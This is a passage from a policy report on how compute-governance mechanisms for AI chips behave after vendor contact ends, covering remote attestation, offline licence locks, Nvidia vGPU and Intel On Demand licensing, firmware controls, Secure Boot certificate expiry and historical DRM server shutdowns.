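Intel abandoned the service fairly considerately, giving customers alternatives and time to switch. The older processors kept their keys and could presumably still sign reports, but the service that had checked those reports was gone. An owner whose processor supported only EPID would have needed new hardware to continue attestation. The later scheme is better suited to a break with the vendor because customers can run their own verifiers with data downloaded from Intel, and they need Intel again only when that data has to be refreshed.

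### False alarms and false passes

RFC 9334 lists three ways attestation can fail: the evidence may not satisfy the Verifier, the result may not satisfy the Relying Party, or the Verifier may be unreachable. All three are visible because the Relying Party doesn't get an acceptable result. The list omits a more dangerous failure, in which a Verifier with old data approves evidence it should have rejected.

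In November 2025, Intel had to warn customers about outdated revocation lists. Researchers on a project called TEE.fail had obtained a genuine SGX attestation key and built a bot that used it to sign fake reports. Intel updated the lists and asked everyone running a verifier to make sure their copy dated from after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November. It pointed out that the fake reports would still pass in the sample verification tool the researchers had released with the bot, because that tool contained an older saved list.

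A verifier with the old list would not detect a fake report, because the report's signature is mathematically valid, its certificates lead back to Intel, and the saved list is an authentic Intel document. Intel's customers could fix the problem by downloading the new list. After a break with the vendor, a verifier might never receive that list, and its operator might not hear that one was needed.

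An independent body could publish its own list of stolen keys for verifier operators to use if they chose. This would work for a widely publicised case such as TEE.fail, but less well for a key that someone reported privately to the vendor or that a hostile state had extracted and kept secret. Even a vendor that still issued revocations might not know about the state's key, so a current revocation list isn't complete protection.

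Visible failures also do harm, mainly to honest holders. Nvidia can repair some Hopper chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements the chip reports. Nvidia warned that repaired chips might fail attestation with several older driver versions, stressed that this did not indicate a security problem, and advised installing a newer driver. If the vendor were no longer there to supply one, the holder would have a sound chip that kept failing the check. The holder could explain why, but a dishonest holder with a modified chip could offer the same explanation.

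Whether a chip can still be verified depends heavily on how the verifier handles missing or expired data. A strict verifier treats it as a failure, while a lenient one continues with the last data it received. The table compares the two after contact with the vendor has ended.

| Event after the break | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The last revocation answer expires | Rejects every chip | Accepts the same chips as before |
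| The certificate for the reference values expires | Rejects sound chips | Accepts sound chips |
| A repair changes a chip's measurements | Rejects the chip | Also rejects it, because the measurements don't match |
| Someone steals a device key | Rejects the forged reports along with all the others | Accepts the forged reports |
| Researchers find a flaw in approved firmware | Rejects the flawed firmware along with everything else | Accepts the flawed firmware |

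The strict verifier soon becomes useless because it gives every chip the same result. With Nvidia's sample answer, that would take a day. The lenient verifier still distinguishes approved from unapproved firmware, but its approvals become less reliable every month. Choosing between them resembles choosing between fail-closed and fail-open designs, except that the verifier's operator makes the choice and the chip keeps running either way.

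The flawed firmware in the last row would still carry a valid signature. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, points out that a signature check at start-up shows that firmware is authentic, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities or that the vendor hasn't revoked it. Attestation is supposed to show both, but it can do so only with current information.

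In Intel's system, whether a machine counts as up to date depends on Intel's latest announcement. When Intel releases a security fix, machines without it eventually change from "up to date" to "out of date". Intel discusses giving users a grace period first, because an immediate change could deny service to a large percentage of a company's users. A verifier that had stopped receiving Intel's data would have no record of the fix and, if it was lenient, would keep reporting unpatched machines as up to date.

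A more useful verifier would report the result of each check and how old the underlying information is. Nvidia's format already allows some of this, because it gives separate results for the signature, measurements, expiry dates and revocation status alongside the overall verdict. A regulator could, for example, accept a chip whose measurements matched and whose certificates were good when last checked in March, and treat that as weaker evidence than a full pass. Unlike a chip that has stopped responding, one that still attests can show that it exists and reports the same firmware as before.

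That evidence is unreliable after a seizure, when the holder has a strong motive to forge reports. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, partly because they are difficult and likely to destroy it. But a state with thousands of captured chips could accept losing some.

### A failed check does not stop the chip

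Attestation gives somebody else information about a chip, but doesn't itself stop the chip from running. In confidential-computing mode, an Nvidia GPU can't run workloads until the user, or the system that manages the machines, sets it to a "Ready" state. Nvidia says that the chip doesn't enter this state automatically after attestation. Outside confidential-computing mode, this step isn't required. Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip that fails its check either, because its agent is read-only.

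Revoking a certificate doesn't disable a chip either. After a seizure, Nvidia could revoke the certificates of the captured chips, and any verifier with current data would reject their reports. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users who see this error stop using the device or software and get a replacement. A cloud customer would probably follow that advice, but an army that had captured the chip would keep using it.

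The design suits its original purpose, which is to let a company renting a chip check that it is genuine before sending confidential data. If the check fails, the company doesn't send the data. The owner of an AI model can protect the model in a similar way. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which covers self-hosted sites, describes a setup in which the model stays encrypted and an outside authority controls the keys. If the chip can't produce an acceptable report, the authority can withhold the key, and the model remains unreadable on that machine.

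Withholding a key protects one model, but the chip can still run any other. A holder with its own model and data needs nothing from the authority, so it can ignore the attestation result or refuse to attest at all. Gu and colleagues observe that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the host computer can interrupt the service at will.

A regulator can respond to a failed or missing report much as it would to a missed ping, by ordering an inspection or refusing to approve more chips. A failed check would stop the chip itself only if the designer made something the chip needs to run, such as a licence, depend on passing the check.

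## What does a licence lock do when licences stop coming?

A missing licence can stop a chip, whereas a missed ping or a failed attestation leaves it running. Whether and when the chip stops depends on whether the licence expires and who controls its renewal. Under one proposal, AI chips would stop about a week after their last licence. Vendors have also sold two weaker locks. Nvidia's slows virtual machines that share a GPU, by default after seven days without contact, while Intel's leaves activated features working indefinitely.

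### How offline licensing works

In January 2024, CNAS and the RAND Corporation both described offline licensing, in which the chip checks the licence itself and needs no network connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a specific design that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update.

A licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, which ticks more than a billion times a second. The regulator signs the file, and the chip then handles it in four steps:

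1. At start-up, once the chip has verified its firmware, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the licence number, so that the same licence can't work twice, and adds the cycles to a meter.
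4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computing until somebody supplies one.

Because a chip halts at zero, a regulator can stop a stolen one by no longer issuing licences for it. The regulator doesn't need to find the chip or send it a command.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. The licence therefore has no expiry date. It lasts about twice as long on a chip that runs half the time as on one that runs constantly, and a chip in a warehouse doesn't use up its licence at all. After a cut-off, a regulator would know how much more use a chip could get, but not when it would stop.

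In this minimal version, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current licence, although unused licences in its memory stay valid. Smugglers have to unplug chips to ship them, so they would lose the rest of the current licence, but an army that captured a data centre with the power on would keep it for each chip. An honest holder would lose several days of use in a power cut, which would matter much more if no new licences were coming.

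The design needs no new hardware if the chip already has signed firmware, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has all three, and roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. Without hardware changes, the lock would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

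Chips already in use are harder to cover because their holders would have to install the update. If governments couldn't compel them to, the proposal is to make the update a condition of easier approval for future purchases, or of the warranty. Neither incentive would work once the vendor relationship had broken down, so the lock would have to be installed before then.

### The regulator signs licences and the vendor signs firmware

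A holder can lose contact with the regulator without losing contact with the vendor, or the reverse. The regulator signs licences with its private key, and the vendor signs the firmware that contains the matching public key. Petrie thinks vendors probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they have conflicts of interest, such as wanting to avoid bad publicity from refusing a customer. Vendors could still distribute approved licences from their existing servers.

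| | Vendor still signs firmware | Vendor has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator still issues licences | Chips work normally | Chips keep running, but nobody can fix the firmware or replace the regulator's key |
| Regulator has stopped | Chips halt when their licences run out, unless the vendor releases firmware that accepts another regulator or removes the lock | Chips halt when their licences run out, and stay halted unless the regulator resumes |

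If the vendor went bankrupt, an honest holder could be little affected, because licences would continue to arrive, perhaps after a delay if the vendor's servers had been delivering them. The regulator would be worse off. If someone stole its private key, the thief could produce licences that every chip would accept, and only new firmware could make the chips reject them. With no vendor to sign that firmware, the lock would in practice stay open permanently, even if it was designed to fail closed.

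The vendor also has more technical power than the regulator, because it can replace the regulator's key and the regulator can't replace the vendor's. This would be useful if a legislature abolished the licensing agency and gave its job to another. It would be a problem if the vendor came under the control of a government that opposed the restrictions.

Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, to reduce the damage from one stolen key. If the vendor relationship broke down and every signature were required, any one regulator could stop the chip by refusing to sign, though a two-thirds threshold might keep it running despite a single refusal.

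Losing the vendor would also make it harder to detect hoarding. Holders could save licences to keep their chips running after a cut-off, so the proposal would let regulators withhold new licences until remote attestation showed that a chip had used its old ones. Without a current revocation list from the vendor, regulators would have to accept weaker evidence or deny licences to holders that had done nothing wrong.

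### How big should the allowance be?

The running time that a licence allows is easy to calculate:

days of use = clock cycles in the licence ÷ (clock cycles per second × 86,400)

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles but doesn't specify a clock speed. At an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last about 6.8 days. A licence for 30 days of continuous use would need about 4.4 times as many cycles.

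The size of the allowance determines how well a holder can withstand an interruption. Suppose a large fleet runs continuously at 1.7 GHz, with evenly spread renewal dates, and each chip receives a new licence just as the old one runs out. The table compares a two-day failure at the regulator with a deliberate cut-off after a seizure.

| Licence length | Clock cycles | Chips that a two-day failure would stop | Seized chips still running a week after the cut-off |
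|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 days | 1.0 × 10^15 | 29% | None |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10^15 | 7% | 77% |
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10^16 | 2% | 92% |
| 365 days | 5.4 × 10^16 | 0.5% | 98% |

With the shortest licences, a weekend failure at the regulator would stop more than a quarter of the lawful chips. One-year licences would avoid nearly all of this disruption, but almost every seized chip would still be running a week after the cut-off.

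If a chip has 12 days of allowance left, a lawful holder can use it through a 12-day failure without interruption, but a thief can also use it for 12 days after a cut-off. Each extra day of allowance adds one day to both.

A regulator can give some chip holders longer licences than others. A hospital in an allied country might get 90 days at a time, and a new reseller with an unclear owner might get a week. This would help if the regulator guessed correctly who was likely to divert chips, but not if an army seized the hospital's chips.

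The right licence length also depends on what the regulator is trying to prevent. A 30-day licence would still interrupt a three-month training run, but even the 6.8-day licence is far too long to stop a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. Lawful holders need licences that outlast the longest plausible interruption in licensing. If a government shutdown closed the licensing office for six weeks, every chip in the fleet that relied on 30-day licences would stop.

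How long a chip can keep running after licences stop coming depends on the total of all its unused licences, not the size of each one. Petrie recommends that chips ideally be able to store several licences, so that they don't stop unnecessarily. Ten saved licences of 6.8 days each would last 68 days, so a regulator that had issued them in advance could no longer cut the chip off quickly, just as if it had issued a single 68-day licence.

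The hardware may rule out very short licences. One secure way to record used licences is to blow eFuses, tiny fuses in the silicon that can't be restored. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused eFuses, and it is unclear how many the H100 has. If each licence needed one fuse, a chip with 100 unused fuses could accept 100 licences, which at 6.8 days each would cover less than two years of continuous use. To cover five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, or longer if power cuts wasted some of them.

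For chips without suitable memory, the proposal instead has the chip make a new request, containing random data, every time it starts. Once the regulator signs the request, the chip runs for a set number of operations. Holders couldn't reuse an old authorisation and presumably couldn't collect new ones in advance. But a chip that restarted while the regulator was unreachable would do no work until contact resumed.

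### Nvidia's lock on virtual GPUs

Nvidia's vGPU (virtual GPU) software gives the seven-day grace period only to a virtual machine that obtained a licence and then lost contact with the server. If the machine couldn't obtain a licence when it started, it runs at full capability for only 20 minutes before the software reduces its compute performance "to an idle level".

Version 16, an earlier release, eventually imposed harsher limits. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed machine slowed down after 20 minutes, and after 24 hours it could no longer run CUDA, the Nvidia platform that most AI software for its GPUs relies on.

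Nvidia enforces the licence in its software, not in the chip. For AI computing, its current documentation describes this enforcement only for virtual GPUs. The version 16 guide also applies it to professional 3D graphics on whole physical GPUs, so the method isn't limited to virtual machines. Enforcement in software is consistent with what happened in Russia, where the cards still worked without licences.

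Some other uses have no technical lock. For example, when a customer runs ordinary office applications on a whole GPU, Nvidia relies only on the licence agreement. A bank in London has good reason to honour the agreement because Nvidia could sue it, but an army that has seized the bank's servers has no such reason.

How long a customer could manage without Nvidia depends heavily on where the licence server is. Nvidia runs the cloud version, which customers can't even reboot, according to its licensing FAQ. If Nvidia withdrew the service, machines with default settings would stay licensed for seven days. The local version runs in the customer's data centre with no connection to Nvidia's licensing portal, so an administrator downloads a licence file from the portal and installs it on the server by hand. Nvidia also offers licence files for individual machines on isolated networks.

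A local server can therefore continue to issue licences after a break, but only until its licence file expires. Starting with release 3.4 of the licensing system, Nvidia made this file valid for three years from download. A customer that downloaded its file a year before the break would have two years left, if the licences it had bought also lasted that long. A new three-year file is equivalent to about 160 of the sample licences in the offline licensing proposal, all issued at once.

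Nvidia described the three-year limit as a security enhancement. To avoid licensing failures, it also told customers to upgrade their local servers to release 3.4 or later before installing version 18 of the vGPU software. Customers that wanted the newer software therefore had to move to a system with the limit. A vendor can use a routine upgrade to shorten the time a holder can operate without it, long before the relationship breaks down.

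Each virtual machine also needs a token, a file that tells it where to find the licence server, and Nvidia set much longer time limits for these. Tokens from the first release had to be installed within 30 days, those from the next within six months, and those from every release since within 12 years. A token installed in time remains valid for the life of the virtual machine, so it is unlikely to stop the machine after a break with Nvidia.

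The local server also needs maintenance. Customers can run up to nine together so that one takes over if another fails, but this doesn't protect them from an expired licence file. When Nvidia retired its older licence server in 2023, it also stopped letting customers download their existing licence files or change their licences, so a customer that had lost its copy of the file could no longer get another. Customers with vGPU software older than version 13.0 had to upgrade it before they could move their licences, because those versions couldn't use the replacement system.

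In Russia, Nvidia seems to have refused renewals without shutting anything down remotely. Andreikovets did not report that Nvidia had cancelled any licences already in force. A company with a long licence and a local server could presumably have continued for some time, while one whose licence was about to expire would have been affected almost at once.

### Intel's permanent keys

Intel On Demand unlocked extra features already built into certain Xeon server processors, including accelerators for compression, encryption and data movement. The ordinary cores worked without an extra licence, so On Demand never controlled whether the processor could run at all.

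Intel's customers could pay according to use or make a one-time purchase that activated a feature permanently, either at the factory or later. For the one-time purchase, Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* explains that the customer receives an authorisation code by email and enters it on Lenovo's website with the processor's unique number. The website then generates an activation key for that processor. The customer installs the key and turns the server off and on again to activate the feature. Lenovo's sample readout shows no expiry date for the activated features.

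The processor stores its licence record in its own memory and can sign measurements of that record for an outside checker, according to Intel (2022). For pay-per-use customers, a meter counts how long each feature is in use, in units of one second by default. Intel had already sold server processors with the main components of offline licensing, namely individual licences, a usage meter and signed reports. But Intel's meter adds up usage to produce a bill, whereas the meter in the AI chip proposal counts down and halts the chip when it runs out.

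Intel appears to have ended On Demand. It archived the project's public repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reported that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have On Demand and that Intel had removed its web pages about it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concluded that Intel had abandoned the programme. It inferred this from the archived repository, missing documents and lack of recent activity, and cited no announcement.

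The archived repository is weak evidence of what existing owners can do. Intel's introduction describes it as documentation of how an operating system communicates with the feature, although Tom's Hardware described it as containing the software needed to support On Demand. Archiving documentation doesn't shut down the service that issues keys. Lenovo's instructions don't prove that the service still works either, since instructions often stay online after a product is discontinued.

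Owners who have permanently activated a feature should keep it, because the licence is in the processor and doesn't need renewal. It is unclear whether owners can still buy new keys. If they can't, any feature they never activated will stay locked, even though they own the circuits. Public documents don't establish what happens to pay-per-use customers' features when the provider ends the service.

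### Restarts and repairs after contact ends

All of these locks allow some use after the last contact. They differ more in what happens when the holder has to restart a machine or replace a chip, which becomes more likely the longer the break lasts.

| Lock | With no interruption | After a restart | After the holder replaces a failed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing (proposed) | Works until its licences run out, then halts | Loses the rest of the current licence and needs a stored one | Needs licences for the new chip |
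| Nvidia vGPU, cloud server | Works fully for seven days by default, then slows | Probably has 20 minutes at full capability | Probably has the same 20 minutes |
| Nvidia vGPU, local server | Works until the local licence file expires, at most three years after download | Gets another licence from the local server | Gets another licence from the local server |
| Intel On Demand, permanent activation | Activated features keep working | Activated features keep working | Needs a new key for the new processor |

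The entries for Nvidia's cloud server are only probable because its documentation doesn't separately describe a restart during a break. According to the documentation, a virtual machine returns its licence when it shuts down and requests one when it starts, so a machine that restarted without a server would seem to fall under the 20-minute rule. If so, a holder expecting seven days could lose nearly all of them by restarting soon after the break began.

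Intel's keys keep working after a restart, but they are lost if the processor fails. Lenovo's website can move a feature from a defective processor to its replacement, but only by generating a new key. If nobody were running the website, the owner would lose a processor's activated features when it failed.

Permanent activation is the best of these arrangements for a customer whose vendor has gone bankrupt. It is also the least useful to a regulator, which would have no control over the feature once the vendor had issued the key. Expiring licences preserve that control, but every lawful holder then depends on someone continuing to issue them.

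A local licence server gives the holder more time without requiring a permanent key. That works reasonably well for sanctions or abandonment, where the vendor and holder might use the time to negotiate or move to another system. It works badly after a seizure, because an army that captured the data centre would also capture the server and up to three years of licences on it.

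## What happens to firmware controls when updates stop?

A licence lock eventually stops a chip that receives no new licences, but most firmware controls keep working without updates. The chip still rejects unsigned firmware and enforces the rules in its installed version, but nobody can change those rules any more. The vendor can't tighten or repair restrictions, and the holder gets no security fixes or support for new software.

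### Why the checks keep working

Secure Boot works without a network, and would still work if the vendor went bankrupt, because the chip already has everything the check requires: the firmware, the vendor's signature on it and the vendor's public key. On Nvidia's H100, a separate security device authenticates the firmware "before permitting the GPU to boot", according to the company's product brief, quoted by Petrie.

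Old firmware releases keep their valid signatures even if they turn out to have serious flaws, so the signature check alone would let a holder go back to a flawed release. Rollback protection prevents this by recording a minimum version number on the chip. The number can go up but not down, and the chip rejects any release below it. Like the signature check, this check is local, so it continues after the vendor relationship breaks down.

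### What a break freezes

Suppose a vendor's firmware limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Version 6 has a flaw that lets holders exceed the limit. Version 7 fixes the flaw and comes with an instruction that makes the chip reject earlier versions. If contact with the vendor then ends, the strength of the limit on each chip depends on which version the chip runs and whether it has carried out that instruction.

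| Installed version | Minimum recorded on the chip | Does the chip still accept flawed version 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Yes, although it has never run it |
| 6 | 6 | Yes, and it is running it now |
| 7 | 5, because nobody raised it | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | No |

Petrie warns that holders could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips last updated before it. He recommends testing every version thoroughly before release and, after a fix, raising the minimum firmware version that chips will accept and using remote attestation to confirm that the minimum has gone up. All of this has to happen before the vendor relationship breaks down, and the last two steps need the holder's cooperation.

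New firmware restrictions take effect only on chips whose holders install the update. This applies to the operating licences that CNAS suggested adding to exported AI chips through firmware updates, and to changes to existing rules. If a regulator lowered the limit on linked chips, for example, chips without the update would keep the old limit.

An honest holder can also be stuck with an old rule. If the vendor went bankrupt, a university could persuade the regulator that it needed a larger cluster and still be unable to raise the limit, because nobody could sign the new firmware.

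The vendor's signing key is another weak point. Petrie notes that anyone who obtained it could make modified firmware look legitimate. The H100's product brief lists key revocation among its security features, but a chip would presumably need to receive the revocation before it could reject firmware signed with a stolen key. If the key leaked after a bankruptcy, chips that were out of contact would continue to accept firmware signed with it.

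### What each side loses

A vendor still in contact with a chip's holder can bundle a restriction with something the holder wants. Nvidia, for example, required customers who wanted newer virtual GPU software to move to a licence server with a three-year limit on its licence files. A vendor that withholds all updates gives up this leverage.

The holder's losses build up gradually. Existing programs run as before, but attackers can keep using any newly discovered flaw, and new AI software may eventually require a driver or firmware version that the holder can't get.

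An unrepaired flaw that lets intruders into a data centre hurts its operator, but a flaw in a usage limit mainly hurts the regulator that wanted the limit. An army running captured chips would be happy for a flaw in the limit to stay unrepaired. A government that bans all updates to a hostile holder therefore denies it security fixes, but also leaves in place any weakness the holder has found in the controls.

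A sanctioned company might still get the fixes despite the ban by obtaining a release through another customer, because Secure Boot checks who signed the firmware, not who delivered it. But the vendor would have lost its usual way of adding new restrictions to the company's chips.

CNAS proposed a stronger arrangement, in which a security module would block any chip that lacked valid, up-to-date firmware, forcing users to install fixes. This is difficult to maintain after the vendor relationship breaks down, because a chip can't detect on its own whether a newer version exists, so someone has to keep sending it that information. If the chip stops working when the information stops arriving, the firmware control has become a fail-closed licence lock. If the chip keeps running, its holder can avoid an unwelcome update by disconnecting it.

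### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has restricted the performance of its own GPUs before, though for commercial reasons. In 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter meant to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying up the stock. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021), the limiter was supposed to detect typical mining work and roughly halve the card's efficiency at it. Notebookcheck put the card's Ethereum mining speed at 25 million calculations a second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million without it.

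*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported that Nvidia told the magazine PC Gamer that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". The company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented removal.

Nvidia then lifted the RTX 3060's mining limit by mistake. On 15 March 2021, TechPowerUp relayed a report that a driver Nvidia had distributed to developers restored full mining performance. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, had the driver and confirmed the result, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. In a statement carried by TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal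 development" and that the company had removed it. Notebookcheck found that people could still download it freely.

The restriction Nvidia introduced in 2021 had held for less than eleven weeks when a driver mistakenly removed it. Nvidia said this happened only "in some configurations", but miners whose cards were unlocked had no reason to stop using the driver.

When this happened, Nvidia was still in business and in contact with its customers, so it could offer them a corrected driver. A vendor couldn't do even that after the relationship broke down. A mistaken release that loosens a control is also much harder to reverse than one that tightens it, because holders will keep the looser version but rush to replace the stricter one.

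The limiter was harder to build than some of the proposed AI controls. It had to recognise one kind of work and leave games alone, whereas offline licensing would switch the whole chip on or off, which Petrie thinks would probably make it simpler. But a simpler control doesn't prevent a vendor from releasing the wrong file, and the holder of an AI chip could have far more money at stake than a miner with a gaming card.

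### The expiry of Microsoft's certificates

A much larger test came in 2026, when the certificates used by Secure Boot on Windows PCs expired in three stages. Secure Boot checks the software that runs before Windows starts, and every Windows device had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, dating from 2011, since the feature was introduced (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft had issued replacements in 2023, but each PC had to install them.

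| What the 2011 certificate signed | Expiry date |
|---|---|
| Changes to the PC's lists of trusted and banned start-up software | 24 June 2026 |
| Start-up software and device firmware from other companies | 27 June 2026 |
| The Windows boot loader, which starts the operating system | 19 October 2026 |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted that PCs without the new certificates would start normally and still receive ordinary Windows updates, but would no longer get fixes for the software that runs before Windows or additions to the list of banned software. Just after the first two certificates expired, Microsoft (2026) added that Secure Boot would stay on and still block threats it already recognised.

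The PCs can keep starting because they still accept software signed before the certificate expired, although Microsoft can no longer use that certificate to sign anything new. In the terms used for AI chips, this is a fail-open design.

The prediction appears to have been right. *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (Digital Matters, 2026) reported on 11 November, about three weeks after the last expiry, that "nothing stopped booting." The article relied on Microsoft's support pages and didn't survey PCs, but a mass failure would have been hard to miss. *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate* (Tittel, 2026) adds a first-hand account of one Lenovo laptop that had the new certificates but had been stuck for several days without finishing the switch to them. Windows still started normally on it.

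Some effects will appear only as new flaws are found. Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals how to verify Windows 11's Secure Boot update* (2026) gives the example of BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023 that used flaws in older Windows boot loaders to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft responds to such attacks by adding the vulnerable boot loaders to a banned list. A PC with only the 2011 certificates can't accept additions signed with the new key, so it will keep trusting any boot loader that Microsoft bans in future. AI chips whose minimum firmware version can no longer be raised would likewise keep accepting versions later found to be vulnerable.

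PCs without the new certificates may also be unable to run later versions of Windows. Digital Matters, summarising a notice that Microsoft published in October, reported that future major releases will not install on them. Microsoft had earlier said in *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) that a PC with expired certificates could still upgrade to a newer version of Windows 11 if it met the requirements. Both statements could be true if the earlier one covered only versions with a boot loader signed under the 2011 certificate. Either way, a holder can't safely assume that a device that runs today's software will run future software.

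### Why some PCs missed the update

Many owners missed the update through no fault of their own. Microsoft could supply the new certificates, but only the PC's manufacturer can authorise changes at the root of Secure Boot, and some models needed new firmware from the manufacturer first. In June, Microsoft warned that manufacturers might no longer support some of these models or be able to provide the firmware. Owners of those PCs could have no way to update, even with Microsoft's help. Microsoft also limited the new certificates to supported versions of Windows.

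This is fairly close to what would happen if an AI chip's vendor abandoned it. A regulator or software company might still be in contact with the chip's holder, but that wouldn't help if the change needed a signature from a vendor that no longer existed.

Installing the Secure Boot update had its own risks. In *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, Collins (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had held the update back from some PCs because it was failing on them. According to Microsoft's FAQ, PCs that have received the update can also fail to start. If the owner resets the firmware to factory settings that lack the 2023 certificate, the PC rejects its own newer boot loader, and the owner has to repair it with a recovery USB stick. If contact with an AI chip's vendor ended partway through a similar change, the holder would need to have saved the recovery tools beforehand.

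Most PCs that miss the deadline can still catch up. According to the FAQ, a PC with expired certificates can install the new ones as long as it can start Windows and receive updates. A cooperative holder could likewise catch up after a temporary break, such as sanctions that a government later lifted, if the vendor still offered a way to do so.

Devices that have been offline are easier to update if the vendor provides for them. Huculak (2026) reported in *Microsoft rushes three Windows 11 updates for PCs missing certificate trust information* that on 26 October 2026 Microsoft released Windows 11 packages for PCs that couldn't receive its normal updates to the list of trusted certificates. The packages removed seven certificates linked to eMudhra, a certificate company, after someone compromised private keys in eMudhra's system. Administrators of isolated networks could download the packages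 and install them by hand, but they still depended on Microsoft to produce them.

The certificates that an update service relies on can also expire. Those used by Windows Update expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. PCs that haven't installed the necessary updates by then will lose access to the service. Owners of supported versions can download the missing update manually, while those with unsupported versions will have to upgrade Windows. Similarly, an AI chip that had spent several years under sanctions could be unable to connect for automatic updates after the sanctions ended, even if the vendor was willing to provide them.

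## What happened to DRM when vendors shut the servers or left?

When a licence server closes, customers can usually keep using what they have already activated, but they can't reinstall it or move it to a new computer. Music stores, software companies and a games publisher have closed such servers, and sanctions have led other vendors to cut off paying customers. In most of the well-documented cases, the vendor gave customers back their access or their money under pressure from those customers, a government or a court. A bankrupt vendor can't do this, and a vendor won't want to do it for an army that has captured its chips.

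Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts what customers can do with their copy of a copyrighted work, such as a song, game or program. It often relies on online activation, in which a program or file works only after the vendor's server has approved it on a particular computer. Some products contact the server once, at installation. Others contact it again when the computer changes, and some games need a constant connection. The more often a product needs the server, the sooner shutting it down affects customers.

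| Vendor and product | Why contact ended | What stopped, or was due to stop | When customers would notice | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, MSN Music (2008) | Store closed | Keys for new or upgraded computers | At the next new computer or operating system | Servers kept running until at least the end of 2011 |
| Yahoo Music (2008) | Store closed | Keys for new or upgraded computers | At the next new computer or operating system | Replacement files or refunds |
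| Adobe, Creative Suite 2 and 3 | Product too old | Activation | Usually at the next reinstallation | Versions without activation, later withdrawn |
| Ubisoft, *The Crew* (2024) | Game closed | The whole game | At once | No offline version from Ubisoft |
| Adobe, Venezuela (2019) | US sanctions | Nearly all accounts | About three weeks after the announcement | Service under a US government licence, plus 90 free days |
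| Microsoft, Nayara Energy (2025) | EU sanctions | Email, messaging and access to data | At once | Full access after about two days |
| SAP, Nayara Energy (2025) | EU sanctions | Patches, new keys and expert help | At the next fault or change | A court order after nearly 14 months |

### The music stores of 2008

In April 2008, Microsoft told former customers of MSN Music, a download store it had closed in 2006, that it would stop issuing licence keys for their songs on 31 August, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft to end support for MSN Music DRM* (2008). The songs would still play on computers that Microsoft had already authorised. But the lock depended on both the hardware and the installed operating system, according to ZKM's *Format Obsolescence*, so a customer who bought a new computer, replaced a hard drive or upgraded Windows would have lost the collection. The Electronic Frontier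 Foundation, an American digital-rights group, reported that Microsoft cited the burden of running the servers and updating their code.

After customers complained, Microsoft promised in June to keep the servers running until at least the end of 2011, according to last100's *MSN Music DRM servers get three year stay of execution* (2008). This gave customers another 40 months to move their songs, but no permanent right to play them. It also roughly restored Microsoft's 2006 commitment to maintain the servers for five years.

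Yahoo announced a similar closure about a month after Microsoft's reversal, and went through with it. According to EFF, Yahoo's store would issue no more keys from 1 October, and the company advised customers to copy their music to CDs. Kramer pointed out in *Yahoo Not Only Shutting Music Store, But Orphaning DRM Buyers* that people who buy a download think they own it, unlike subscribers, who know they are leasing music. A week after its first notice, Yahoo offered refunds or coupons for DRM-free MP3 replacements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rethinks, offers refunds for DRM-wrapped songs* (2008).

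Yahoo shut its DRM servers on 30 September. *Yahoo Shuts Down DRM Servers Today, Reimburses Customers* (Sinnott, 2008) quotes EFF as saying that vendors in this position must either keep supporting the technology or compensate customers fairly. The American baseball site MLB.com promised to replace, at no extra cost, purchased downloads that no longer worked, according to Streaming Media's *When DRM Key Servers Vanish Where Do Users Turn*.

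A chip vendor would find it much harder to compensate customers. Replacing a song costs almost nothing, but the 8,000 AI chips that reportedly reached Russia through India were worth $300 million, and a company in liquidation couldn't refund that much. Keeping a licence server running for a few more years would be far cheaper, but someone would need the signing key and a reason to use it.

### Adobe's unlocked versions

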